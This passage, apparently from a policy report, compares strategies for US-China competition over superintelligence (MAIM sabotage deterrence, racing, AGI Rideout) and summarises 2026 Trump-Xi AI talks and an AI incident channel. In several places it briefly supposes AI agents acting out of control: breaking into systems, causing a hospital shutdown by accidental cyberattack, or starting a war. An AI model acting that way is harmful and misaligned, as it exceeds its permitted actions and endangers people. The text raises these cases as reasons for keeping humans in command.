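| Means | Hardening and dispersal | Mazarr | The project looks like a bid for dominance, or the attacker uses heavier weapons |
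| Means | Tighter security | Hendrycks and colleagues, against terrorists | The rival can no longer see enough to be reassured |
| Escalation | Hotlines | The American and Chinese governments | A guilty state can use them to deny responsibility |
| Escalation | Limits on targets | Mazarr, as a promise not to attack AI projects | Lists of protected sites help an attacker |
| Escalation | Separate military computing | Delaney, for those who prefer MAIM | Military sites become more tempting targets |

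### Choosing a strategy

The measures Hendrycks and colleagues propose for MAIM are meant to keep sabotage possible while making it less deadly and less likely to happen by mistake. They therefore combine transparency with placing data centers in remote areas, and do not rely on making the data centers invulnerable.

Delaney lists measures for two opposing goals, without assuming that MAIM is the right one. Someone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence might support remote data centers and less than the highest security. They might also want to make Chinese leaders more worried about superintelligence and to prepare war plans for halting a rival's project. Someone who prefers the race would harden data centers, learn to train models across many sites, convince China that it won't be crushed, and threaten severe retaliation for sabotage.

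A government that picked measures from both lists could end up worse off than if it had followed either list alone. If Washington persuaded Beijing that superintelligence would decide everything and then began to harden its data centers, it would give China a stronger motive to attack and a reason to do so before the work was finished. It is also hard to threaten retaliation and reassure a rival at the same time, although a threat that clearly applied only to attacks would be less alarming than a general display of force.

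Besides verification research, Delaney recommends more research on AI safety and greater awareness of AI risks in the US government, regardless of which list one prefers. Safety research would shorten any pause that became necessary, and greater awareness would lead the government to supervise American developers more closely. Greater awareness could also make officials more willing to attack a Chinese project, so it matters whether they learn mainly about the danger of losing control of AI or the danger of losing the race.

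Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy aims for the United States to survive an AI race rather than win it. They see the danger in an all-out race driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, and they want the United States to keep its options open however AI develops. The strategy's protective measures are also on the pro-race list. Unlike MAIM, it doesn't depend on either country being able to sabotage the other.

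The main limitation of preparing to survive a rival's AI breakthrough is that it reduces only the preparing country's motive to strike. If the United States expected to survive Chinese AGI, it would have less reason to bomb China, but China would still fear American AGI unless it had prepared too. Some American preparations could even increase that fear, since a defense against AI-enabled missiles might also stop Chinese retaliation.

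Mazarr's proposals for society as a whole have fewer drawbacks. He recommends much stronger cybersecurity, disaster recovery, and training people to cope when normal systems fail. These measures would protect a country against terrorists and accidents as well as hostile states, while adding little to its power to attack. They are expensive, though, and would not help a government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent.

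### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the May and September meetings produced agreements to improve communication on AI risks, among other things.

China's Commerce Ministry said the US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It also announced a channel for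 communicating about AI incidents.

Before the September summit, Bessent said the risks under discussion included uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48. In a speech on November 10, he said the two sides also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, the public statements still didn't explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

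Outside experts expect the channel to cover mainly accidents. Triolo told VOA that a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. Kyle Chan gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A warning through the channel could keep a government from mistaking an accident for sabotage, which would remove one path to war. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would also include deliberate attacks using AI, and thinks both leaders should be told quickly of any incident affecting nuclear command.

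When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

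The understanding could make it less likely that an AI system starts a war by itself. It would not restrain a preventive strike on data centers, because a president who personally ordered one would be following the rule.

United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed November 27 as the date of the next AI dialogue. There is no confirmation that it took place. The Shenzhen summit fell within the November deadline and touched on AI, but it was not the separate session officials had been preparing.

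The announced subjects do not include an attack by one government on the other's data centers, perhaps partly because economic officials lead the dialogue. The two militaries hold separate talks. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on November 2 and 3, and officers discussed safety at sea and in the air in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A promise to leave each other's AI projects alone, as Mazarr proposes, would need the agreement of the people who command the missiles and the hackers.
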